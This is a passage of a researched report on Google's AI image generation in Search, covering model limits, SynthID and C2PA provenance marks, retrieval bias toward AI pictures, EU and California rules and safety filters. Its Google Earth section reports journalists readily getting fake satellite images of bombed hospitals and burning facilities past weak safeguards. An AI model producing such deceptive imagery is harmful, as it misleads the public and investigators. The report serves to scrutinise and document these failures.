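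Lite has probably dropped in the ranking since July. Google alone has released two newer image models and said the first, Nano Banana 2.1, outperformed its earlier models "across the board".

### Where the model goes wrong

Google DeepMind's list of areas for improvement starts with small text, which Lite often blurs. Lite also handles long paragraphs and full pages of writing poorly. A prompt such as "draw a one-page menu with 40 dishes and their ingredients" would show these problems. Lite makes pictures only at 1K resolution, so each of the 40 lines on a square menu would be about 25 pixels high, including the space between lines.

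Larger lettering can go wrong as well. On the day of the release, the software developer Simon Willison asked Lite for a crowded scene in the style of the *Where's Waldo?* books, with a raccoon holding a ham radio for the reader to find. The result, published in *Nano Banana 2 Lite* (Willison, 2026), shows a woodland festival with two banners that read "FOREE'S FESTIVAL" and "FOREST FIVAL". The signs for the bandstand and the acorn fair were spelled correctly. Willison still preferred the picture to the results from other Nano Banana models in April. This is one picture from one prompt, but it illustrates how an image can win a vote despite visible spelling mistakes.

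Lite also sometimes confuses left and right. Someone who asks for "a living room with the sofa to the left of the fireplace and a bookcase to the right" might get the two swapped, but they would see the mistake immediately and could try again. The same mistake would be harder to catch in a response to "draw a table setting that shows which side the fork goes on", because the person asking doesn't know which side is correct.

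The same difficulty is much worse with factual pictures. Given the prompt "make a chart comparing a heat pump and a gas boiler by price, efficiency and lifespan", Lite could draw the chart neatly and spell every label correctly but still get the numbers wrong. In its model card, Google DeepMind describes Lite as "still limited" in world knowledge, three-dimensional reasoning and factuality, but also recommends it for complex infographics and historically accurate scenes. Its product page tells users to verify any output that depends on data. This is sensible advice, but it asks a lot of people who came to a search engine to find the data.

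Other problems mostly affect people who upload pictures. Users can draw on a photograph to mark the changes they want, but Lite may follow only part of the instruction or leave the drawn marks in the finished picture. It occasionally copies part of the original directly into the result, and it may also change a person's appearance. These faults would have mattered more in AI Mode than in the July feature, which started from text.

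### Why access to web search matters

Some image models can use search grounding, in which the system runs a web search and gives the model the results, so that the picture doesn't depend entirely on training. Nano Banana 2 can use both text and images from the web in this way (Raisinghani, 2026, *Nano Banana 2*). One of Raisinghani's sample prompts asks for a Cubist picture of the Clos Lucé museum and tells the model to search for visual references first. Without those references, a model that had seen few photographs of the building in training might invent its appearance.

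Google does not offer search grounding in the developer version of Lite, and the model's knowledge ends in January 2025. If someone asks for "a chart comparing the phones that came out this autumn", the model has no information about those phones and may draw older ones or make up the specifications.

A Google test gives some idea of how much search can help. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* reports that Nano Banana 2 scored 1074 for the factuality of its infographics on its own and 1114 with thinking and search switched on. With a 40-point lead, the version with thinking and search should win about 56% of comparisons. Thinking and search raised the overall preference score by only 6 points, from 1073 to 1079, so they helped more with factuality. Google DeepMind switched on both together, so search may account for only part of the improvement.

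The version of Lite in Google Search would not have this handicap if Google gave it facts from the web pages behind the overview. Lite would not need its own search tool to use them, and its input limit of 65,536 tokens leaves room for tens of thousands of words. Outside developers can do something similar because Lite supports function calling, which lets a model request information from other software, including a search tool the developer provides.

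Google has not disclosed whether it passed such facts to Lite. If it did, the phone chart was much more likely to be right, although the model might still fail to copy the correct figures legibly into the picture.

### What changed with Nano Banana 3

Nano Banana 3 seems to target several of Lite's weaknesses, especially in editing. According to Keverenge, it can find the outline of an object that the user taps, scribbles on or describes, and change that object without altering the rest of the picture. A user could rewrite a poster's headline without disturbing the layout, a kind of edit on which Lite scored badly. The model can also split a flat picture into layers and fill in what was hidden behind an object, so a user who moves a chair sees a plausible stretch of wall where it stood.

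Google also promises better spelling, more consistent characters and more accurate pictures of real subjects. These claims come from a product launch and don't show how often Nano Banana 3 still puts a wrong number in a chart.

The new model produces pictures at 1K or 2K. A square 2K picture has about four times as many pixels as one from Lite, which should help with small text. Google can also enlarge pictures to 4K or 8K, but this does little to correct lettering that was wrong in the original.

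People using Search may not get all of this. Keverenge describes the model across many Google products, some of which have their own editing tools. In its notice about Search, Google mentions only step-by-step editing and transparent backgrounds, which are useful for stickers and logos.

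## How generated images are marked and checked

A picture from one of Google's image models can carry up to three marks. SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, is a pattern of small changes to the pixels. C2PA metadata is a signed record attached to the file that describes how the picture was made and edited. The third mark is a visible symbol, such as the sparkle Google puts in the corner of many pictures from the Gemini app.

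Google DeepMind's developer documentation for Nano Banana 2 Lite, the model Google chose for the July feature, lists SynthID as "Always On", together with C2PA, but lists no visible symbol. The documentation describes what outside software receives from the model, and Google could process a picture differently before showing it in an AI Overview.

Images generated in AI Overviews almost certainly carry a SynthID watermark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025), a technical paper from Google DeepMind, reports that the system was watermarking all of Google's AI-generated imagery. The images are less certain to carry C2PA metadata because Google has introduced it product by product. In November 2025, Google said in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that it would add the metadata to Nano Banana Pro images in the Gemini app, Google Ads and Vertex AI, its cloud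 service for developers, but did not list Search.

If AI Overviews add no symbol, someone who comes across a copy of a picture later has nothing visible to go on.

### The record attached to the file

C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that wrote the standard for these records, which are also called Content Credentials. When a program generates a picture, it can create a cryptographically signed record that says AI was used and includes a digital fingerprint of the picture. If someone later changes the picture or the record without signing it again, checking software can detect the mismatch. Google sits on the coalition's steering committee and helped develop version 2.1 of the standard, which has stricter checks against tampering, according to Google's *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA*.

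The signature makes it hard to pass off a false record as genuine, but the record can still be lost. A screenshot is a new file without the old metadata, and many websites discard metadata when they process uploads. Gowal and colleagues write that metadata is often lost by accident and is trivial to remove deliberately.

A watermark in the pixels doesn't depend on the file's metadata, but it holds much less information than Content Credentials. Raisinghani presented the two as complementary when announcing Nano Banana 2, since Content Credentials can show how AI was used as well as whether it was used.

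### How SynthID works

SynthID marks a picture after the image model has finished generating it. A separate neural network called the encoder makes small changes across the picture that should not be visible. The changes depend on what the picture shows, which makes it harder to copy the pattern from one picture to another.

Later, another network, which Gowal and colleagues call the decoder, examines a picture and calculates a score for how likely it is to contain the watermark. The decoder never receives the original picture or the user's prompt. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system reports a watermark. The system can also withhold a result when the score is unclear.

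The researchers designed the two networks to work as a pair. In simplified form, training looks for the encoder *f* and the decoder *g* that make this quantity as small as possible:

average of [ loss(*g*(*t*(*f*(*x*))), yes) + loss(*g*(*t*(*x*)), no) ], while *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here *x* is a picture and *t* is a random edit, such as a crop. The first term penalizes the networks for missing the watermark in a marked picture after the edit. The second penalizes them for finding a watermark in an unmarked picture. The condition at the end limits *d*, the visible difference between the picture and its marked copy, to a maximum of ε. A larger ε would make the watermark easier to detect after heavy editing, but people would be more likely to see it.

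The encoder can also hide a short message, or payload, which could identify the model or company that made the picture. The version tested in the paper holds 136 bits, enough for about 17 ordinary characters. A longer message would make the watermark more visible or more fragile.

SynthID adds its watermark after an image is generated, while some other watermarks are part of the generation process. This means SynthID works with any image model, and Google could move Search from Lite to Nano Banana 3 without designing a new watermark. The extra step makes the wait slightly longer, though Google DeepMind aimed to add less than 10% to the generation time, or under 0.4 seconds for an image that takes four seconds.

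### How well the watermark performed

Google DeepMind's experiments used SynthID-O, a version it offers to other companies. The results are therefore good evidence about the method but don't directly measure the version in Google Search.

To test whether the watermark is visible, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures with Imagen 2, an older Google model. The set included photographs, logos, pixel art and line drawings. Human raters reported visible flaws, giving 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones for each watermarking method. The researchers also included ten pictures with obvious flaws and excluded raters who missed too many of them.

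SynthID-O added fewer visible flaws than any of the seven other watermarking models in the comparison. Simple pictures, such as logos with large areas of one color, are the hardest to mark invisibly because they have few places to hide a change. Gowal and colleagues mention that a system could leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked, so there may be exceptions to "Always On".

For the detection test, the researchers used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and 30 kinds of everyday edits. They set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly report a watermark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the most severe edits. The table shows how many marked pictures each system detected. WAM, a watermarking model from Meta, was the strongest competitor overall.

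| Edit | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, maximum strength | WAM, random strength | WAM, maximum strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to shape or position | 99.98% | 99.97% | 84.34% | 76.04% |
| Loss of image quality | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.38% |
| Several edits combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 96.08% | 55.96% |
| All edits | 99.98% | 99.72% | 90.62% | 83.37% |

Cropping and rotation count as changes to shape or position, and compression presumably counts as a loss of quality. The researchers reported results only by group, so a good average could hide one especially damaging edit. But even in the hardest group, which combined edits at maximum strength, the watermark was still detectable in about 98 of 100 pictures.

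The hidden message was more fragile. Under the same combined edits, the decoder read 89.46% of the bits correctly, so about 14 of the 136 were wrong. Without error correction, it could often detect a watermark but not read the message reliably.

None of these tests measured what happens when someone tries to remove the watermark. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. They also consider forgery, in which someone adds a watermark to a real photograph to make it look AI-generated. Forgery could be just as harmful as removal, for example if a politician used it to discredit an authentic picture.

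### How often a positive result is right

A false alarm rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but its effect depends on how many of the pictures being checked have a watermark. Suppose someone checks 100,000 pictures, of which 1% are AI images marked with SynthID. At the average detection rate of 99.98%, the detector finds practically all 1,000 marked pictures. It also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other 99,000, or 99 pictures. The chance that a positive result is right is therefore:

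1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 99) ≈ 91%

The figure would be about 99% if 10% of the pictures were marked, but about 50% if only 0.1% were.

This matters most for a search engine that scans everything it indexes. Someone who checks a single picture usually has a reason to suspect it, so the picture is more likely to be AI-generated to begin with and a positive result is more convincing. The 0.1% rate comes from an experiment with severe edits, and Google's public tools may use a stricter threshold.

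### From a download to Google Images

Suppose someone uses Google to generate a picture of a nautical bedroom, downloads it and posts it on a decorating blog. The blog's software shrinks and compresses the picture and removes its metadata. Google then finds the page and adds the picture to Google Images.

If the picture had a C2PA record, the record is now gone. In 2024 Google announced that "About this image", a Search feature that gives background on a picture, would use C2PA metadata to show whether AI had created or edited it. The feature would find no such metadata in the bedroom picture on the blog. The SynthID watermark has probably survived, since it was built to withstand everyday changes such as shrinking and compression.

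A reader who finds the bedroom in Google Images and wonders whether it exists can open the picture in Lens, AI Mode or Circle to Search and ask whether it was made with AI. 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio* reports that Google announced these checks in May 2026. The reader can also ask Gemini in the Chrome browser or upload the picture to the Gemini app. By May, people had used Google's SynthID checks 50 million times.

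These tools have mostly looked for Google's own watermark. Gemini can also read C2PA metadata, according to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. The best option for other companies' watermarks is SynthID Detector, a separate website. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, it detects watermarks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow.

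Google opened the website to everyone on 7 October 2026, after more than a year of limited testing. It can highlight the parts of a picture that contain the watermark. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, criticized the requirement that users sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

Gemini's answers need some care because the app uses its own reasoning as well as the watermark, and language models can be badly biased when they judge a picture by its appearance. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared how several models classified real and generated faces. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly classified 96.2% of the AI portraits but only 31.8% of the real photographs. Llama 4 Maverick had the opposite bias, correctly classifying 98.5% of the real photographs but only 9.1%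 of the portraits made with ChatGPT-4o. Gemini may do better than either, but a report that it found a SynthID watermark is still much stronger evidence than its judgment that an image looks generated.

### What a negative result means

If no tool finds a mark, the bedroom image could still be AI-generated. It may come from a model that doesn't use SynthID, such as many of those that people can run on their own computers. It may have a watermark that the chosen tool can't read. For example, a check that looks only for Google's mark could miss a picture made with ChatGPT. Heavy editing or deliberate removal may also have destroyed the watermark.

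OpenAI takes the same view of its own checking tool, which gives no definite result when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark. A negative result from Google's tools means only that they found no sign of these companies' AI, which is weak evidence that the picture is a photograph.

A positive result doesn't show that AI generated the whole picture, because Google's watermark can also appear on pictures that its AI only edited. If someone photographs their bedroom and asks Nano Banana to paint the door red, the result may have a watermark even though most of the image is still the original photo.

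### Whether search systems prefer AI-generated pictures

Generated pictures in an image index compete with photographs for the top positions. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this competition is fair in text-image retrieval models, which score how well each picture matches a written query and sort the pictures by score.

The difficult part was making generated pictures that closely matched the photographs, because otherwise a higher rank might only mean a better match. The researchers took photographs from Flickr30k and MSCOCO, two research collections with five captions for each picture, and used a language model to merge each photograph's captions into one description. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then made several pictures from each description, and the researchers kept the one most similar to the photograph.

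Five people compared the pairs to check for an unfair advantage. On the Flickr30k pairs, they found the photograph more relevant to the caption 46% of the time, the generated picture more relevant 14% of the time, and the two equally relevant the rest of the time. A fair system should therefore have ranked the photographs at least as high as the generated pictures.

Most of the six models did the opposite. The table shows how often each kind of picture came first when the collection contained both.

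| Retrieval model | Flickr30k: photograph first | Flickr30k: AI picture first | MSCOCO: photograph first | MSCOCO: AI picture first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE | 26.4% | 32.0% | 19.3% | 22.1% |
| NAAF | 21.9% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| FLAVA | 8.9% | 61.3% | 20.5% | 44.1% |
| ALIGN | 35.8% | 41.6% | 30.7% | 34.8% |
| BEIT-3 | 39.8% | 39.8% | 34.9% | 34.6% |
| ViLT | 28.6% | 32.7% | 26.6% | 29.9% |

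In the remaining searches, some other picture came first. The size of the bias varied widely between models. On Flickr30k, FLAVA put the generated picture first about seven times as often as the photograph. BEIT-3, the model that most often put one of the two correct pictures first, showed almost no bias in which one it put there, but it still favored generated pictures slightly when the researchers counted the top three results.

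Xu and colleagues traced the bias to a signal in generated pictures that the models detect but people don't see. They estimated this signal and added it to the models' numerical representations of real photographs. The photographs then ranked first more often than the generated pictures. In another experiment, they replaced a growing share of the photographs in one model's training data with generated pictures, and the bias increased. This could create a feedback loop in which search engines promote AI pictures, developers collect those pictures as training data, and the next search engines promote AI pictures even more.

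Penalizing a model during training for scoring a generated picture above its matching photograph removed almost 90% of the bias in first-place rankings. Stronger correction made the model heavily favor photographs. A search company using a similar system could therefore choose how much to favor either kind of image.

Researchers have found similar preferences in video and text retrieval. *Generative Ghost* (2025) found that video retrieval models tend to rank AI-generated videos above real ones, and that this preference grew when the generated videos incorporated material from real footage. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier work that found the same preference in text retrieval and examines how additional training affects it.

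None of these experiments tested Google Images. Google can also use the text around a picture and the quality of the website, which might outweigh a small bias in the image model. The generated pictures in the 2023 study came from an older model, and newer models could leave a weaker or stronger signal. The study gives a good reason to test Google Images for this bias, but it can't show how large the bias would be there.

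Google has said little about how it ranks AI-generated pictures. In 2025, a spokesperson said that the visual results in AI Mode did not explicitly distinguish them from real photographs. That rules out a deliberate preference based on origin, but not an unintended one. Since 2023, Google's general guidance to websites has been that it rewards quality content however it is produced, and treats mass-produced material meant to manipulate rankings as spam. That policy would allow the nautical bedroom image to rank above a photograph of a real room.

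### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that AI generated or altered it. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.

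In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give generators released before 2 August until 2 December to meet the marking requirement. This includes Lite, which was released in June. Generators released since 2 August got no extra time. Violations can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't mention SynthID or C2PA. A company has good reason to use both a watermark that survives editing, for robustness, and a shared metadata standard, for interoperability. In June, Google's list of countries where AI Mode can create images left out the EU, but the Act can also cover companies based elsewhere when people use their systems' output in the EU.

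Article 50 separately requires people and organizations that use AI professionally to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The term covers realistic pictures that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The blog's imaginary bedroom probably doesn't qualify because it resembles no particular room. A hotel that advertised an AI-generated picture as one of its own rooms would find it much harder to argue that the rule didn't apply.

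California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, 2 August 2026, after the state postponed it from January. It covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users and are available in California. They must put a hidden disclosure in each picture, giving the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The picture can contain this information or link to a permanent website that does. C2PA metadata has room for all of it, but a watermark as small as SynthID-O's would probably have to hold an identifier that can be used to look up the rest.

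The California law also requires companies to offer users a visible label, which users can decline. Lite's documentation doesn't mention a visible symbol, but Google would need to provide the option somewhere in its products. Companies must also offer a free, publicly accessible detection tool. SynthID Detector is free, but the sign-in requirement that Simons criticized could raise doubts about how publicly accessible it is. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

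On 1 January 2027, California will extend the rules to large online platforms, including stand-alone search engines with more than two million monthly users. They will have to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and let users inspect it, and they must not knowingly remove it. Google Images seems to fall within this definition. The rule would help with pictures that still have their C2PA record when Google indexes them, but the bedroom picture on the decorating blog has already lost its record. It is unclear whether a SynthID watermark alone would count as data that follows such a standard.

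## What the generator refuses, and what happened in Google Earth

Watermarks help people identify AI-generated pictures. Google also has rules about what its models should draw, and it uses filters to enforce them. It has published the rules in some detail but has said very little about how well the filters work. In the summer of 2026, outsiders could test similar safeguards through a new Google Earth feature, which Google withdrew after a day.

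### What the rules cover

In its model card for Nano Banana 2 Lite, Google DeepMind lists six kinds of content that its safety policies aim to prevent:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- hate speech, such as dehumanizing members of a protected group
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide
- harassment, such as encouraging violence against people
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus

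Google applies this framework to its generative AI models in general, so some of the items suit chatbots better than image generators. Bad medical advice, for example, is mostly a problem in text, although a chart showing the wrong dose of a drug would presumably count too. The list doesn't mention elections, invented news events or pictures of real people.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified in December 2024, covers more of these subjects. It sets out what users may do, while the model card describes what the model should produce. The table combines the two.

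| Subject | What Google forbids | What the written rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | Intimate images without consent, impersonation meant to deceive, and violations of privacy | No general ban on drawing a named living person |
| Minors | Content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation | No general ban on ordinary pictures of children |
| Elections | Misleading claims about democratic processes, if meant to deceive | No general ban on pictures of candidates or polling stations |
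| Sexual images | Sexually explicit content, such as pornography | Google may make exceptions to its user policy, for example for art or education |

Google's filters may be stricter than its written rules, so the last column doesn't show what the generator will actually draw.

Several of the rules depend on what the user intends. Suppose two people ask for a realistic picture of the US Capitol under water, one to plan a film and the other to post it as news. Google's policy allows the first use and forbids the second, but the model receives the same request from both.

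Google does not seem to have separate rules for images made in Search. Its help page for creating images in AI Mode gives an age limit and daily limits but no content rules. Search Engine Roundtable's *All Of Google Search Content Policies In One Place* (2021) lists dangerous, harassing and hateful content among the categories in Search's long-standing content policies. But those policies mention neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode, according to *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American organization that reviews technology for children. Google's general policy on generative AI is therefore the best available guide to what people may create in Search.

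Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations, according to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It notifies users who break the rules and may restrict repeat offenders' accounts, though they can appeal. Account restrictions would be much less of a deterrent to someone who could create images without signing in.

### Where a limit can act, and what it can miss

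Developers can first try to prevent harmful images before training, by removing abusive or pornographic pictures from the training data so that the model has fewer examples to learn from. This works less well for harmful combinations of ordinary things. A model trained on photographs of floods and of the Capitol can generate a picture of the Capitol flooded, and removing either kind of photograph would make little sense.

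The model card also mentions "conditional pre-training" without explaining it. The term usually means labelling the training data, for example as acceptable or unacceptable, so that the model learns the difference and developers can steer it towards acceptable output.

Developers can then train the model further on examples of good responses, including refusals, and reward it for outputs that people rate highly. Because this training produces a tendency rather than a fixed rule, the model may fail to refuse a harmful request that differs from its training examples. It may also refuse a harmless request, such as one for an anatomical diagram, that resembles those it was trained to refuse.

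Once the model is in a product, separate software can check each prompt before the model generates an image. But a prompt may reveal very little about the potential harm. "Add a crater" is harmless if the picture shows the Moon, but could be harmful if it shows a hospital in a war zone. The check would need to cover the starting picture and the rest of the conversation, and even then it couldn't detect what the user planned to do with the result.

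A check on the finished picture can catch nudity or gore that the prompt didn't mention. The Gemini app may remove images when its systems detect a possible violation, according to Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*. But software that examines only the picture can't tell whether the event shown happened or whether the person shown agreed to appear. The check also makes users wait longer.

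Google DeepMind lists safety filtering among its "product-level mitigations", which suggests that filters can differ between products that use the same model. It also describes testing Lite during and after training, with specialist teams trying to make it break the rules. The card doesn't report how often they succeeded.

Two failure rates would be useful here: the share of harmful requests that get through and the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Suppose people make 25 million image requests in a month, and one in 1,000 breaks the rules. If the safeguards get 1% of each kind wrong, the results are:

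25,000 harmful requests × 1% = 250 harmful pictures

24,975,000 harmless requests × 1% ≈ 250,000 mistaken refusals

These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might hesitate to make its filters stricter. Blocking some of the remaining 250 pictures could mean refusing many thousands more people who asked for something harmless.

### One day in Google Earth

Google Earth lets people explore satellite and aerial pictures of the planet. On 30 July 2026, about two weeks after announcing image generation in AI Overviews, Google added an image generator to the web version of Earth. The generator used Nano Banana 2, a more capable model than Lite. Bryan Horowitz, a product manager, presented it as a tool for teachers, architects and people planning a home. *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026) suggested using it to restore the ruins of Pompeii, fill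 an empty lot in Tokyo with shops, or add a cabin beside a lake.

The user moved the map to a place and clicked "Create image". Earth captured the view and sent it to the model with the user's typed description of the change. According to Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, people could refine the picture and save it in an Earth project, but could not download or share it directly. They could still take screenshots.

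Journalists and researchers immediately tried darker requests. Henk van Ess, who investigates online material, asked for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR, the American public radio network. Brumfiel reported that NPR had also easily made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of a flooded US Capitol complex.

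Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* reports that Joseph Cox of the technology news site 404 Media used AI in Google Earth to add a blast crater to an image of Los Angeles and protesters outside Google's California campus. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) describes how its reporter added missile sites to images of Iran and craters to an American air base.

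Google first defended the feature, saying that it prevented people from creating images on harmful topics and that its SynthID watermark would identify the pictures as AI-generated. In the tests, however, the feature produced images of several invented attacks and disasters, which were among the most obvious ways to misuse a satellite image generator. The tests don't rule out that Google blocked other material, such as pornography.

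Google withdrew the feature on 31 July. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) quotes its statement, which acknowledged that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world". The company said it had seen professionals use the generator for worthwhile purposes, but also screenshots of pictures that appeared to violate its policies. It promised to work on "stronger guardrails".

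Reuters' *Alphabet rolls back AI image generation in Google Earth* (2026) pointed out that Google did not specify which kinds of images had violated its policies. The omission matters because a journalist who publishes a fake image of a crater to warn readers about the tool isn't trying to deceive them. Google may have had other screenshots in mind, or it may have decided that the pictures were too risky regardless of intent.

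The best-documented examples are demonstrations by people who openly said their pictures were fake. Hong (2026) wrote in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* that users had made false images "meant for disinformation", but the two examples in that passage match van Ess's tests. The case is therefore strong evidence that the safeguards were weak, but much weaker evidence that anyone used the tool to fool the public during its one day online.

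Google called the withdrawal a pause. A week later, on 7 August, Hong reported that Google had not immediately responded when Fortune asked whether the feature would return. It is unclear whether Google restored it later in the year.

### Why fake satellite pictures caused such alarm

Investigators use satellite pictures to check claims about wars and disasters in places they can't reach. Jake Godin, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told NPR that such pictures had been "kind of a safe bet" because they were hard to fake. Few organizations have a camera in orbit, so the source is usually a known company or institution.

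Early in the 2026 war with Iran, before the Earth feature was released, fake pictures circulated of a damaged American base in Bahrain, apparently made with Google Earth imagery and Google's AI. Real satellite images later showed that the base had been hit, but the damage looked different. Godin expected the new feature to make such fakes more common by putting the imagery and the AI in one place. By the same reasoning, withdrawing the feature made them less convenient to produce, but still possible.

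Critics also worried that people would dismiss real pictures. Van Ess argued that once everyone knew the tool existed, an official could call a genuine photograph of an atrocity AI-generated. Filters can't prevent this, because the official doesn't have to generate anything. A reliable way to show where the photograph came from would help more.

According to Google's help page, every picture from Earth had both a visible and an invisible watermark, but Hong reported that Google had used only digital watermarks that people couldn't see. Even a visible label may not be enough. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong that ordinary warnings often fail to stop people from following harmful AI advice. Her ongoing research deals with text, so it doesn't show how people would react to a labelled picture of a burning building.

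### What carries over to Search

The Earth generator started with a real view of a place, so in a fake picture of an attack, the roads, coastline and surrounding buildings could match the map, and only the damage was false. The version of image generation announced for AI Overviews starts with text, so the model has to invent the surroundings or draw them from what it learned in training. An investigator would therefore have a better chance of finding a mistake, such as a street in the wrong place. AI Mode is closer to the Earth generator in this respect because users can upload a photograph and ask for changes.

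The setting also made the Earth pictures more believable. People open Google Earth to see what a place looks like, and an overhead view suggests that a satellite or an aircraft took the picture. A generated bedroom in an AI Overview isn't presented as a view of a real place. But people might mistake a realistic picture of a public event for a photograph, especially if they saw it in a shared screenshot of a Google results page, beside links to real websites. Google warns that AI Overviews may contain inaccurate or offensive information, but people who see only the picture elsewhere won't see that warning.

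In both products, people have to ask for a picture. Google's rule that the July feature should respond only to explicit requests does little to protect people who see the picture later. Every fake in Google Earth began with an explicit request, so that rule would not have prevented any of them. The August recipe experiment had the opposite problem because it showed searchers illustrations they hadn't asked for.

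The most useful lesson for Search is that Google needs to test the whole product as well as the model. Evan Hill, who investigates visual evidence at the Washington Post, wondered publicly whether anyone at Google had tried to misuse the Earth feature before its release. A picture of a crater might pass a general safety test but be a serious problem when the model adds it to a satellite view of a real hospital. For Search, the equivalent tests would include news events, medical charts and pictures of real people, because people look these up.

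### Tests and incidents in Search itself

There appear to be no published systematic tests of what the image generator in Search refuses. The closest evidence is the two pictures of the search marketer Wil Reynolds that Hobson and Schwartz got from AI Overviews in November. They show that Google did not block every request for a picture of a named living person, but not how it would handle requests to depict a politician, a private individual or someone in a humiliating scene.

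It is also unclear how Google's rule on consent applies to such pictures. Its enforcement page gives "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of a privacy violation. The rule clearly seems to cover uploading a private photograph of a neighbor, but it is less obvious whether it covers a drawing that the model makes from a well-known person's name. Companies have reason to be careful. Meta dropped a feature that generated images using public Instagram accounts after widespread criticism over privacy, according to Reuters.

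Common Sense Media tested how AI Overviews and AI Mode handled questions about deepfakes, using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. Both products gave practical advice on making deepfakes. The tests ended on 1 July, before Google announced the new image feature, and covered written answers, not generated pictures. Google has since said it made changes in response to some of the prompts, but Common Sense Media did not verify those changes before publishing.

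The same assessment found that safeguards can differ between AI Mode and AI Overviews. On mental health questions that called for a hotline or medical referral, AI Mode provided one 77% of the time and AI Overviews 58%. Their image filters could differ too, so a good result in AI Mode would not show that image generation in AI Overviews was safe.

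## The new Google Images homepage and how it chooses pictures

The redesign moves the search bar from the middle of the Google Images homepage to the top, and the gallery fills the rest of the page. The bar keeps all its old features, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026), so people can still search with typed words, speech or a picture. The address is still images.google.com.

To save a picture, the user clicks on it, opens the three-dot menu above it and chooses the save option, as Engadget's *Google Images is getting a makeover for its 25th anniversary* explains. The Collections tabs are above the gallery, and a separate page for saved items has one tab for collections and another for all saved pictures.

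Google describes the gallery as "updated in real time", but Kellett did not explain what he meant by this. It could mean that Google adds new pictures soon after websites publish them, changes the selection as the user clicks and saves, or just shows a different set on each visit.

### How far the rollout had gone

Little public evidence shows how many people had the gallery by December 2026. Google does not seem to have announced that the US desktop rollout was complete, or that the gallery had reached phones or other countries. Screenshots that news sites published in July show the design, but not how many people could use it.

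*Google app’s Images tab may get a major redesign with more control* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 27 November 2026) described the image feed in Google's phone app and some unreleased changes to it, but did not mention the desktop page. Companies rarely announce that a rollout has finished, so this omission doesn't suggest that the desktop rollout failed.

### Whether this is the biggest redesign in 25 years

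The headline of Sweezy's article calls this Google Images' biggest redesign in 25 years. Google's post calls the page "brand new" but doesn't rank it against earlier redesigns. Schwartz's *Google Image Search drops clean search box and adds gallery of images* makes the narrower claim that it was the biggest change yet to the homepage.

Engadget, however, thought the interface looked much the same as before. The sources disagree probably because they are comparing different pages. Engadget refers to an "Image results page", which appears after a search and has long been a grid of pictures. Sweezy also describes the old design as a "wall of thumbnails", which fits the results page but not the homepage. Gizmodo and Schwartz both describe the old homepage as little more than a search box, so its change to a gallery is obvious.

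Google's earlier redesigns mostly changed what people saw after searching.

| Date | Main changes | Page | Who received them |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Closely packed tiles, continuous scrolling and previews under the mouse pointer | Results | Everyone, planned within a week |
| January 2013 | Large previews inside the results page | Results | Users worldwide |
| September 2018 | New ranking priorities, page titles under pictures and Google Lens | Results | Titles on desktop, after mobile; Lens weeks later |
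| August 2019 | A side panel that keeps the selected picture in view | Results | Desktop users |
| July 2026 | A personalized gallery before any search | Homepage | Signed-in US desktop users, in English |

The 2010 redesign of Google Images was also a major change. The index had grown from 250 million pictures in 2001 to 10 billion (Reisinger, *Google spiffs up Images search as 'visual Web' grows*, 2010), and the old grid made it slow to look through them. The new layout put up to 1,000 pictures on one page, so users no longer had to keep clicking "next". Google also enlarged the thumbnails and removed the text beneath them (Search Engine Land, *Google Revamps Image Search, Debuts Expanded Image Search Ads*, 2010). The service had a billion page views a day (Weintraub, *Google event*, 2010), and a tenth of users had the new version on the day of the announcement.

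Until 2013, clicking a picture in Google Images opened a separate page, with the source website loading in the background. Hongyi Li announced in *Google Images* (2013) that a preview would open among the results instead, and that users could move through the previews with the keyboard. The 2019 side panel served a similar purpose by keeping the selected picture beside the results as the user scrolled, which made it easier to compare products such as jackets. VentureBeat reported that launch in *Google Images gains product metadata and sidebar comparison tool* (2019), and Google said it had "overhauled" the desktop service.

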